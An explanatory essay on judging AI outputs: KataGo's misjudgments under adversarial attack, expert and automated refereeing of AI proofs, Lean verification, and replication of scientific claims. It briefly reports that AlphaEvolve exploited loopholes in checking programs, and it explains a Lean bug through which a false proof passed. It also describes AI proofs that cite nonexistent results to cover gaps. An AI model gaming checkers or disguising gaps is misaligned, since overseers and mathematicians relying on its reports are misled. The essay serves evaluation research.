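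Something similar happened with awari, a board game that researchers have solved completely. Before it was solved, people thought the two leading programs were nearly perfect. Husna and Müller cite a later comparison with the solution, which found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. The programs had earned their reputation by beating other players, none of whom could expose the programs' mistakes.

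### Confidence in lost positions

Endgame problems are rare in ordinary play, and an engine might be very reliable everywhere else. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat it. The second program was poor at normal Go, but according to Husna and Müller, programs trained this way won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% against KataGo with some search.

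In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% by move 9, and a strong human would have agreed. The attacker then spent more than a hundred moves surrounding a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with replies that someone who had played for a few months might have found, but it made none of them. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which rarely arise in normal games.

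In a second game, KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at its next turn, above 99% four moves later, and below 1% again at move 266. Such swings are a sign that the engine cannot evaluate the position reliably. They are visible to anyone who reads the evaluations move by move, but a person who looked only at move 248 would have seen a confident verdict. Searching longer did not always help, and in some of these positions KataGo failed to find the right move even after a billion visits.

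AlphaEvolve similarly exploited loopholes in its checking programs. KataGo's error rate in ordinary games is therefore a poor guide to how often it misjudges moves that another program found by searching for KataGo's errors. AlphaGo played Move 37 before KataGo existed, so that move was not found this way.

Developers have tried to fix the weakness by training on positions like those KataGo misjudged. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but attackers newly trained against the defences beat all three, and most of the new attacks were variations on the old one.

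Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who discussed KataGo with Frank Lantz in August 2026, says the well-known trick with ring-shaped groups no longer works. He believes many other weaknesses exist, including some that people would find hard to recognise. Both claims can be true, because fixing one cause of false verdicts gives an evaluator little evidence about causes nobody has found yet. The ring-shaped groups became famous partly because people could understand them so easily.

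People can sometimes find KataGo's mistakes without a hostile program. Morse recalls that Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, sometimes said when reviewing his own championship games that KataGo had recommended the wrong move and that another was correct. In Morse's experience, weaker players, by contrast, have become far too sure that a move is right once KataGo agrees with it.

### Verdicts that changed with more analysis

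KataGo's developers have had to correct many of its verdicts while building its books of analysed positions for small boards. They noticed that an ordinary search spends little time on moves that the network initially rates poorly, so it may miss surprising moves that work. The book-building program therefore lets KataGo pick its top choice, then bans that move and makes it search the others. According to KataGo's notes, this procedure has exposed many blind spots.

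The number of corrections depended heavily on board size. On the 7-by-7 board, KataGo's evaluation of the main openings hardly changed even as the book grew fiftyfold. On the 8-by-8 board, it changed several times. One line that had looked like a draw after millions of visits turned out to lose, and at least one move that KataGo had evaluated as losing proved to be as good as any other. On the 9-by-9 board, the standard network was not good enough, so the developers spent three months training a special one. When they enlarged the 9-by-9 books by about 70% in February 2026, some positions only a few moves into the game still changed from drawn to won or lost, or the reverse.

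A useful way to test any judge that can't consult an exact answer is to give it much more time, force it to consider options it dismissed, and count how often its verdict changes. Stable verdicts aren't proof, according to the notes on the 7-by-7 book, because an engine can repeat the same mistake at every depth. But frequent reversals show that earlier verdicts deserved less confidence. The full board has more than four times as many points as the 9-by-9 board, and nobody has analysed the position after move 37 nearly as thoroughly.

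A judge can also improve by training on the specific problem it has to judge. The 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is reputed to be the hardest Go problem ever composed, and some of its early choices matter a hundred moves later. In 2019, every engine that people had tried on it failed badly, but human analysts had worked out a line in which Black won by three points. According to Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, he then trained the program on this one problem for a week. About 70% of the practice games began from positions in the problem, and Wu didn't tell KataGo which moves humans thought best.

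KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days of training. This supports the move fairly strongly, since the program had not been directed to look for it. KataGo also proposed three new moves, after which White appeared to win by one or two points. Early human analysis seemed to support them, but Wu did not reach a firm verdict because the program was still overconfident or underconfident in some lines. Before the training, a reviewer would have been better off trusting the human experts than an engine that could beat all of them in ordinary games.

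Even in ordinary games, engines can't separate moves that are very close in value. Morse guesses that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than 14 points, and perhaps by only 7. If KataGo makes about 130 moves in a game, it loses an average of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 points a move. This rough estimate suggests that when KataGo rates one move a tenth of a point above another, the ranking may well be wrong. A verdict that a move loses ten points is much more reliable, except in the kinds of positions where the engine has a known blind spot. So "about as good as the alternatives" is a more defensible verdict on move 37 than "best" or "second best".

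### The best move against a particular opponent

Shin's match with KataGo in July 2026 showed why even a perfect engine would not settle every argument about a move. Shin received a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

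At the start of the third game, Shin's handicap was worth 18.5 points and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Yet Morse says professionals lose about 90% of their casual games against FineArt, another top engine, with the same handicap. Both figures can be right because an engine's winning percentage describes what would happen if players of roughly its own strength took over both sides. It doesn't predict how a human will do against the engine from the same position.

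The same applies to single moves. Imagine Shin leads by 12 points and has two options. One keeps the whole lead but starts a fight that he would misread one time in five, losing the game. The other gives up two points and leaves nothing to fight over. A perfect player wins with either. An engine that compares scores marks the second option as a two-point mistake, but Shin should choose it. Morse thinks Shin made this kind of choice repeatedly in the third game, where he gave back 7 of his 18.5 points, much of it on purpose, to keep the position simple.

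KataGo has a setting for playing against weaker opponents. Its developers trained a version that could search more deeply than its opponent, so it learned to play moves that a weaker player would find hard to answer. Some of these moves would be poor against an equal. An evaluator will call them mistakes if the standard is perfect play, but good if the standard is results against weaker players. Either verdict means little unless the evaluator says which opponent the move was for.

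Shin faced this problem at KataGo's first move of the match (move 3, counting his two handicap stones). KataGo approached one of his corner stones from an unusually large distance. As Morse recalls from an interview, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was playing moves designed to exploit him rather than the best moves. He played too cautiously, fell into difficulty, and then attacked too hard to make up for it. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) also links the heavy defeat to an unexpected early move.

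Morse had drawn the same conclusion as Shin when he saw the move. But he says the handicap setting was off, and that without it KataGo should almost never play there. A small random element in the program's search makes the move possible, but Morse still has no good explanation for it. Shin seems to have read a plan into a move that may have had none, much as Kasparov's team did in 1997. The mistake hurt him whether or not the move was good, because he changed his own play to fit an intention he had only guessed at.

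KataGo made a comparable misjudgment in the second game, when the players entered one of the most complicated known opening sequences. According to Morse, the sequence would be very hard for anyone who had to work it out at the board, and KataGo cannot account for the possibility that a human opponent may have memorised it. Shin had memorised it, partly by studying KataGo's answers. The sequence filled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up.

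Later in that game KataGo attacked, and Shin said that for a time he thought he had lost. He calmed himself, calculated the position and found the reply that kept him ahead. 羊城晚报 explains that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents are almost certain that it has worked out what follows. The engines are so strong that this assumption is usually right, but it stops people from checking for exceptions. Morse notes that when people ran KataGo at home with far more search time, it chose different moves at some points in the fight.

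The day after the match, Shin Jin-seo said that he did not think he had beaten the AI, and that without a handicap humans still struggle to hold out even at their best (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*).

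## AI proofs checked by referees and by computer

Unlike a Go move, a proof consists of reasons, so a competent reader should be able to check it without being a better mathematician than its author. Even so, experts sometimes reverse their verdicts on AI proofs within days. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research problems that they had solved privately, as part of a project called First Proof. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its answers on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but had concluded it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought at least five of the ten answers had a high chance of being right.

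Selection may have been part of the trouble. For some problems, OpenAI's staff chose the best of a few attempts by their own judgment, which tends to favor attempts whose quality they overestimated (the winner's curse). First Proof did not grade any answers in that round, so the first verdicts came from OpenAI, which had produced the proofs.

### What the First Proof referees decided

The organisers ran the next round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues describe in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). In late May they gave four AI systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no human help. Each problem had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Several public models had failed on all ten in preliminary trials, so the results are weak evidence about easier problems.

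The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, who met at Harvard in June. Two or three of them refereed each solution and gave it one of four grades:

- Essentially flawless: any disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but repairing the way the solution carries it out would take significant work.
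- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The line between minor and major revisions mattered most, because only the first two grades counted as a pass. Referees who were unsure had to call the revisions minor if they would trust a specialist to make the correction without anyone reviewing it. Referees could not fail a comprehensible, correct proof, however badly it was written.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
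|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions (44%) passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because of a technical failure. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions admitted that they were incomplete, so a careful reader would not have mistaken them for proofs.

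The referees seem to have disagreed little about which solutions should pass. In their written summaries, the editors describe two clear disagreements over a grade, neither of which affected whether the solution passed. One referee wanted minor revisions to a solution of problem 1 that another thought essentially flawless, and the referees of a solution to problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

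A later study, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), gives indirect evidence of the same thing. To build a test for automatic graders, the researchers dropped one error-ridden system and then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed solutions and three correct ones. If the dropped system was Momus, the other three had exactly 13 failing solutions, so no referee can have wanted to pass any of those. Those three systems also had five solutions that the editors called essentially flawless, so two of these must have received a lower grade from at least one referee.

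Agreement among referees shows that they are consistent, but they can still be wrong. These referees could ask one another mathematical questions, and they worked fast. Their meeting lasted two days, while review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The magazine gave the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten because some answers were close to the pass line.

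### Careful steps around a missing one

Many of the failures were similar. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the AI solutions tended to explain the routine parts of an argument in great detail but gloss over the hardest step, calling it standard or citing papers that do not contain it.

On problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote at length about easy material, then covered the crucial step with one vague paragraph and citations to important but irrelevant works. On problem 4, it quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such statement. On problem 5, it overstated a real result, claiming that a property holds everywhere when the result shows only that it holds almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding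 this error.

Careful detail is therefore weak evidence that such a proof is sound. If a 12-page proof has its only error on one page, a referee who checks three pages at random will miss it 75% of the time and be impressed by the three good pages. The referee would do better to work out which step makes the problem hard and check that step first.

Rejecting a proof does not show that its conclusion is false. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 depended on a result that it cited from the literature but that does not appear there. After spending a lot of time on this result, the referees thought that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Rejecting the solution was still correct, because it left this step unproved.

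How much a proof may leave out also depends on the grader's standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two sets of grading instructions, each for a different collection of proofs. Under the instructions for olympiad solutions, a missing argument is a substantial fault if it is both necessary and nontrivial. Under those for expert-level work, the same gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it that nobody has shown to fail. A proof with a hard unproved lemma can therefore fail under the olympiad standard and pass under the expert-level one. First Proof's referees were closer to the olympiad standard. One of them wrote that the approach in a solution to problem 10 works, but still asked for major revisions because the main technical result had no proof.

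A system can pass without answering the whole question. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians who set it had proved the inequality only for p up to 10<sup>−46</sup>. ProofCouncil did not cover that range, but proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, apparently for the first time, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. All three referees recommended minor revisions and rightly judged the mathematics correct and new, but the complete answer is still unknown.

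Problem 5 produced the best example of a surprising output that held up. It asked whether a heat equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run statistical state. Before the test, the contributors had written that the problem was difficult because one term in the equation is too irregular for the classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem. ProofCouncil first proved an estimate that controlled the irregular term, and then used a Girsanov argument after all. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, and it established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. Because the contributors recorded their expectation in advance, the evidence that the route was unexpected does not depend on anyone's memory.

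### The third batch

In October 2026 the organisers repeated the exercise with five systems, ten problems and about 30 referees. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees worked double blind and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Separate scores matter because a correct proof can still have poor attribution. In June, ProofCouncil had produced a proof that was correct apart from minor faults but adapted parts of a published paper line by line without citing it. The editors said this would probably get a human author rejected at once.

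ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven. In its press release, First Proof (2026) adds that every problem was solved by at least one system, and that only four of GPT-6 Astra's solutions had adequate citations. The other systems solved four, three and none. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness was scored from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

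First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, a system would gain on average by answering only if its probability of being right was above one half. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Its total of three was lower than MerLean's four, but its record of three right out of five answered is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a submitted proof.

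### Counting the problems that AI did not solve

First Proof's samples are small, but anyone can count the failures. The largest release of AI mathematics is harder to interpret. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

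Some mathematicians gave their first reactions before anyone could have read more than a fraction of the manuscripts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which its editors describe as a snapshot of gut feeling, Tim Santens says one of the results had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick from ergodic theory, along with two papers that use it, in the solutions to two very different problems. Sauer's reaction is more informative because it describes something specific in the proofs, but it doesn't show that they are correct, since a faulty proof could use the same trick.

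Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of those it tried. The company described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems (6% of all those tried), and claimed special cases for another 27%. Besides the three withdrawals, 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

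The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, which is a lower bound on the error rate after one day of public reading. All three contained the same sign error, so the figure counts one mistake three times. The 9% figure is not an estimate of how often the model's proofs are right. Admitting failure to find a proof does readers no harm, but a convincing wrong proof might. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases without knowing what the model returned on the other 3,600 or so problems, and OpenAI published prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs.

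The screening of 700 Erdős problems with Google's Gemini had a lower yield. It produced seemingly new solutions to five problems (0.7%), or 1.9% counting the eight whose solutions were already in print. *From Solvers to Research* treats finding an old solution and producing a new one as different contributions, and an evaluator should too. Finding a published proof that mathematicians had overlooked is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the next original argument will be sound.

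### What Lean checks

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. For these results, the number of attempts and the reactions of experts no longer matter much.

Lean checks the steps of a proof with a small core program called the kernel. Other parts of Lean may suggest steps by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel accepts only what follows from the stated axioms and results it has already checked. Any gap in a proof has to be marked with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for.

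Some mathematicians now wait for a computer to verify a proof before they announce it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution, written fully in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, published three results that Lean had verified and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. Waiting can delay a correct result, but it helps avoid announcing a wrong one.

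A theorem that passes the computer check is proved. People still have to work out exactly what the theorem says, and they can get that wrong in more than one way.

The statement in code may not be the intended one, as with the ambiguous "density" in Erdős's problem. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement in the announcement, which readers can easily confuse. Lean verifies the proposition. Somebody has to read both the proposition and the theorem to check that they match, and judging the achievement also takes knowledge of the earlier literature. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

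The definitions may also describe objects that don't exist. Suppose someone defines a "golden prime" as an even prime number greater than 2. Lean will accept a proof that every golden prime is a perfect square, and also a proof that none is, because there are no golden primes. The mistake is obvious in this example, but it can be very hard to see in a long project with hundreds of interlocking definitions.

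### An attempt to prove too much

Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026), in *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*, explain how they looked for such mistakes in their own code. The conjecture is that the only complete positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a class of curved spaces, are the examples already known. Mathematicians had proved it up to dimension 16, and the team, which used language models extensively, extended the result to dimension 56.

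Lean's library lacks much of the geometry the proof needs, so the Lean version, about 240,000 lines long, takes up to 17 published results as assumptions. This could have made the theorem worthless in two ways. If no space satisfied the definitions, the theorem would be true but would apply to nothing. If one of the assumptions was false as written in Lean, nobody could ever prove what the theorem assumes.

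When the code still had 48 assumptions, the team had an AI agent running GPT-6 Astra work on it for several hours. The agent had to either prove the conjecture in dimension 15, which the team thought was out of reach, or find a counterexample to one of the assumptions. Contradictory assumptions imply every statement, including ones that nobody should be able to prove, so a quick proof for dimension 15 would have been a warning that something was wrong with the code.

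The agent did not prove the result for dimension 15, but by reading the 48 assumptions critically, it found that two were wrong. One correctly encoded a published statement that was itself false, and the other did not match the published version. The team says it would not have been easy to derive a contradiction in Lean from either. An agent that only tried to prove more than the assumptions should allow could therefore have failed and reported the code as sound, with both errors still in it.

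The team corrected both errors and then proved most of the assumptions in Lean. The code also contains about 500 new definitions, and the team estimates that 40 to 50 of these would take significant work to verify. However, that estimate comes from a sample of 50 in which GPT-6 Astra marked seven for deep review, a proportion that would suggest about 70. Constructing one of the known spaces in Lean would completely rule out empty definitions. The team has not yet done this and considers it one of the most important remaining tasks.

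The team's evidence that the Lean proof is not vacuous is indirect but fairly good. For instance, an automated comparison of the Lean code with a nearly final manuscript found small errors in the manuscript, which would be unlikely if the code were vacuous. The team concludes that the formal proof is no more likely to be misleading than their written proof is to be wrong. The theorem would be false only if both proofs failed in compatible ways, so having both gives a reader better grounds for belief than having either alone.

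### A false proof that Lean accepted

The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a few lines of code that Lean marked as a valid proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The company, which audits software security, found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

The trick uses a function that extracts part of a string of text. When the function is called for one byte at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version that the computer runs returns the whole original text. Lean can therefore "prove" that the same text is both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

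The false proof uses an option called native_decide, which tells Lean to trust the result of running compiled code instead of having the kernel check the reasoning, so the kernel was not at fault. Anyone can detect this by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs depend on at most three standard axioms, and the false proof depends on a fourth. Lean's developers fixed the most dangerous part of the bug within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days.

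The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, including 4.32.0, the version OpenAI specified for a set of ten results in August 2026. This alone is no reason to doubt those results, because the bug affects only proofs that use native_decide, and printing a proof's list of axioms shows within seconds whether it does. Evaluators should run this check routinely. AI systems such as AlphaEvolve have exploited loopholes in other checking programs, and a system that searches long enough for anything Lean will accept might find a loophole before it finds a proof.

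### Objections that were themselves wrong

False rejections, in which a referee faults a correct proof, get less attention than false proofs. One well-documented case involves the ten results of August 2026, which range from coding theory to quantum information. An internal OpenAI model produced the arguments and later wrote them out in Lean, with no gaps in the main results.

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten results. In one of them, a reviewer had found an apparently serious error in the chapter on quantum games. A lemma there seemed to use the probability of success where the argument needed the probability of failure. In OpenAI's typeset manuscript, the symbol has a bar over it, which makes it the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The reviewer's reasoning was sound for the extracted formula and could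 even have supported a counterexample to it. The revised audit withdraws the objection.

This is the same kind of mistake as a Lean proof of the wrong statement, because the reasoning is correct but concerns something nobody had claimed. A reviewer can easily avoid it by looking at the typeset page before publishing an objection that depends on a sign, a bar or an index. The Lean check also gave this reviewer a reason to doubt the objection. The written text could still have contained an error, because people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help before the model wrote the Lean version. But when Lean has accepted a theorem and a reader seems to have found a fatal flaw in its proof, a bad copy is one of the first things to rule out.

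After 18 assessments, no confirmed error remains in any of the ten main results. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the assessments differ greatly in depth and some reviewers took parts of the proofs on trust. One reviewer of the eighth chapter, on the volume of convex bodies, asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify, but offered no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki call this "verification incomplete", a useful category because a referee who can't follow a step has learned something about the exposition but very little about whether the theorem is true. Lean had already verified this theorem, provided that the encoded statement is the intended one, so the reviewer's complaint is about whether people can learn the argument from the manuscript.

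### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Another of the August results refutes a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. Mathematicians can construct a von Neumann algebra, an infinite-dimensional system of operators, from any group. The construction usually loses information, so very different groups can produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group for a class of especially rigid groups. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of different groups in this class that all have the same algebra.

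J. L. Nielsen has objected to this counterexample. A second disproof exists, so the effect of any such objection depends on whether it also applies to that one. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, constructs one explicit pair of different groups in the class that have the same algebra. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement, and both sides state that they worked independently.

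Both constructions build their groups by letting one group, H, act on another, D, and both use a Fourier transform to show that the resulting algebras depend on less information than the groups do. To make the groups different, OpenAI's model kept H fixed and changed D, so that in its basic example one group contains elements of order four and the other doesn't. Zhou kept both H and D fixed and changed only how H acts on D.

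If OpenAI's way of telling its groups apart contained an error, OpenAI would therefore lose its infinite family, but Zhou's pair would still disprove Connes's conjecture. An error in the Fourier step would threaten both disproofs, but that step rests on standard theory. An objector would also have to explain why Lean accepted OpenAI's main theorem, by finding a fault in the encoded statement, its definitions or the checker. Concluding from a gap in OpenAI's manuscript that the conjecture has not been disproved is a false rejection.

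Zhou's result is not fully independent evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, found most of the construction, and two models from one company may share blind spots. Zhou then revised and checked the material, a colleague read the manuscript carefully, and Lean checked selected parts. Those checks are better reasons to trust the result than the agreement of a second AI system.

A later theorem can also confirm an earlier one by implying it. Another of OpenAI's August results shows that it is hard to approximate the nearest point of an n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of n<sup>1/400</sup>. Sienicki and Sienicki report that a mathematician named Song has since raised the factor to almost n<sup>1/8</sup>. Any method that achieves the tighter approximation also achieves the looser one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions. Song's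 work would then support OpenAI's conclusion even if OpenAI's own proof had a gap.

### How well automatic graders match referees

Thirty specialists can grade a few dozen proofs in two days, but nobody can assemble specialists for every manuscript that an AI system writes. Most of these manuscripts also have no Lean version, so researchers are trying to automate refereeing. A system that produces good proofs may still grade proofs poorly. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when it graded olympiad proofs.

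Their own method makes it harder to overlook a step that assumes more than the argument has shown, even in a long, careful proof. A language model first rewrites the proof as a set of small modules, each of which states what it assumes, what it concludes and why. The model then checks each module separately, taking the modules it depends on as given. In one olympiad solution, for example, the method caught a step that misused an earlier result. The result says that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative, but the step used it as though all the numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2.

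On the 16 First Proof solutions, the method found 66% of the 24 errors that referees had identified, and 77% of its objections matched one of those errors. A plain AI judge, which used the same model to read the whole proof, found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched one. Some of the method's unmatched objections may have identified real errors that the referees missed.

The test set makes any grader look better than it should in one respect, because it contains only solutions that every referee considered essentially flawless or that every referee considered seriously flawed. Barkallah and colleagues left out solutions needing minor revisions, which are the hardest to classify correctly and were most of the passes in June. Unanimous cases give cleaner labels, and the omission is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the data, since Mohammed Abouzaid, a co-author of the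 paper, also helps to run First Proof. With only three correct proofs in the set, the results also can't show how often the grader would reject a correct one.

On a larger set of 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight attempts. If a proof passes only when every attempt finds nothing wrong, more attempts mean fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Users can choose the number of attempts to suit their purpose. Someone screening thousands of manuscripts for a human referee might prefer one, while someone about to build on a theorem might prefer eight.

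Comparing an AI's answer with a known solution can also produce wrong verdicts, because a system that states the right answer after a bad argument can still score well. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports grades that a language model gave by comparing the system's results with First Proof's published answers, and it warns that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

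The opposite error is to reject a correct proof because it differs from the reference. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared AI proofs of Euclid's propositions with those in Thomas Heath's edition. Two of the paper's authors rechecked the 29 errors the judge had flagged and confirmed 26. The other three were false rejections, involving two propositions. The AI system had been given versions of these propositions that covered only square numbers, and it had proved them as stated. The judge marked the proofs down for omitting cubes, which Heath's proofs also cover.

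## Scientific claims tested by repetition and experiment

We need experiments, not proof checkers, to establish that a drug slows lung scarring or that a grey powder is a new compound. Because one experiment can succeed by luck, someone else should repeat it. The best-known figures on how often published findings are confirmed when the experiment is repeated come from psychology.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 scientists, repeated 100 experiments from three leading psychology journals, using the original materials and consulting the original researchers. Fabry and Fischer (2015) report in *Replication* that 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, but only 36% of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were on average half as large as in the originals.

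The collaboration also collected ratings of how surprising each original finding was. More surprising findings replicated less often (a correlation of about −0.24). A correlation of that size would appear if 48% of the less surprising half of the findings replicated and 25% of the more surprising half did. The editors of Psychological Science warned of a "troubling trio" of features that seem to go with failed replication: a small study, a result that only just reaches significance, and a surprising finding. *Binge eating among older women* cites this warning, and looked for the same pattern in three separate samples because of such worries.

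The link with surprise has two plausible explanations. Surprising hypotheses may be true less often, and this low base rate makes any passed check less convincing. Or editors may accept weaker evidence when a finding is exciting. The first explanation should apply to AI systems as much as to psychologists. The second depends on how journals choose papers, so it applies to AI only where somebody picks out the most striking outputs to publicise.

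The 36% rate doesn't apply directly to AI because it describes peer-reviewed papers in one field, and the rate varies with what people choose to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 14 of 26 experiments replicated. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* judged each repeat by five criteria and counted it as a success if it met at least three. Under that rule, 40% of positive effects replicated, compared with 80% of findings that there was no effect. Most AI discoveries that people announce are positive, so the 40% rate is the fairer comparison. Most human claims of a positive effect in preclinical cancer biology therefore failed the same test that an AI's claim about cancer cells would face.

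A replication can also fail when the original claim is true. Suppose an experiment only just reaches significance and the true effect is exactly as large as it measured. A second experiment of the same size will fail half the time, because its result is as likely to land below the threshold as above it. If there is no effect, it will fail about 97.5% of the time. One failure therefore only halves the odds that the effect is real, whereas one success multiplies them by 20. In practice, such results replicate less than half the time, because published effects tend to be inflated. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that a same-sized repeat of a just-significant result is three times as likely to fail as to succeed.

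### An answer that the laboratory already had

Repeating an experiment is slow, and testing a new hypothesis from scratch can take decades. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) say in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that this is why they instead asked an AI system a question that a laboratory had already answered in work not yet published.

José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London studies cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that sit in a bacterium's chromosome and can build a shell to travel in. Identical cf-PICIs had turned up in different bacterial species, which was puzzling because the viruses whose machinery they use usually infect only a narrow range of hosts. After years of experiments, the team found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

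In 2024 Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Two days later it returned five explanations. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the top-ranked one was the team's own, and Penadés emailed Google to ask whether somebody had got into his computer, but nobody had.

Critics soon pointed out that Co-Scientist had been given material close to the answer, including the team's 2023 paper on how these elements take tails from viruses. A contributor to the forum discussion *sparks of original thought* concludes from this that the system was interpolating from what it had been given, "rather than generating fully novel ideas". Penadés replied that the pieces of the answer had all been published but were scattered, and that the system put them together.

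He has a point, because his own team wrote the 2023 paper and still missed the answer. They had assumed that an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, and later discovered that it can also use tails floating outside the cell. The criticism concerns how original the hypothesis was and doesn't affect whether it was correct. It does make the match less surprising than the BBC headline *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* suggests. The scientists spent much of those years proving the idea, which Co-Scientist did not attempt.

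The way people framed the question may also have helped the system. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the research question, the introduction and the list of references. People who already knew the answer had chosen them, and an introduction written with the answer in mind tends to include what matters and leave out the dead ends. A researcher who doesn't yet know the answer can't give the system that help. In a future test, a colleague who doesn't know the result could write the brief.

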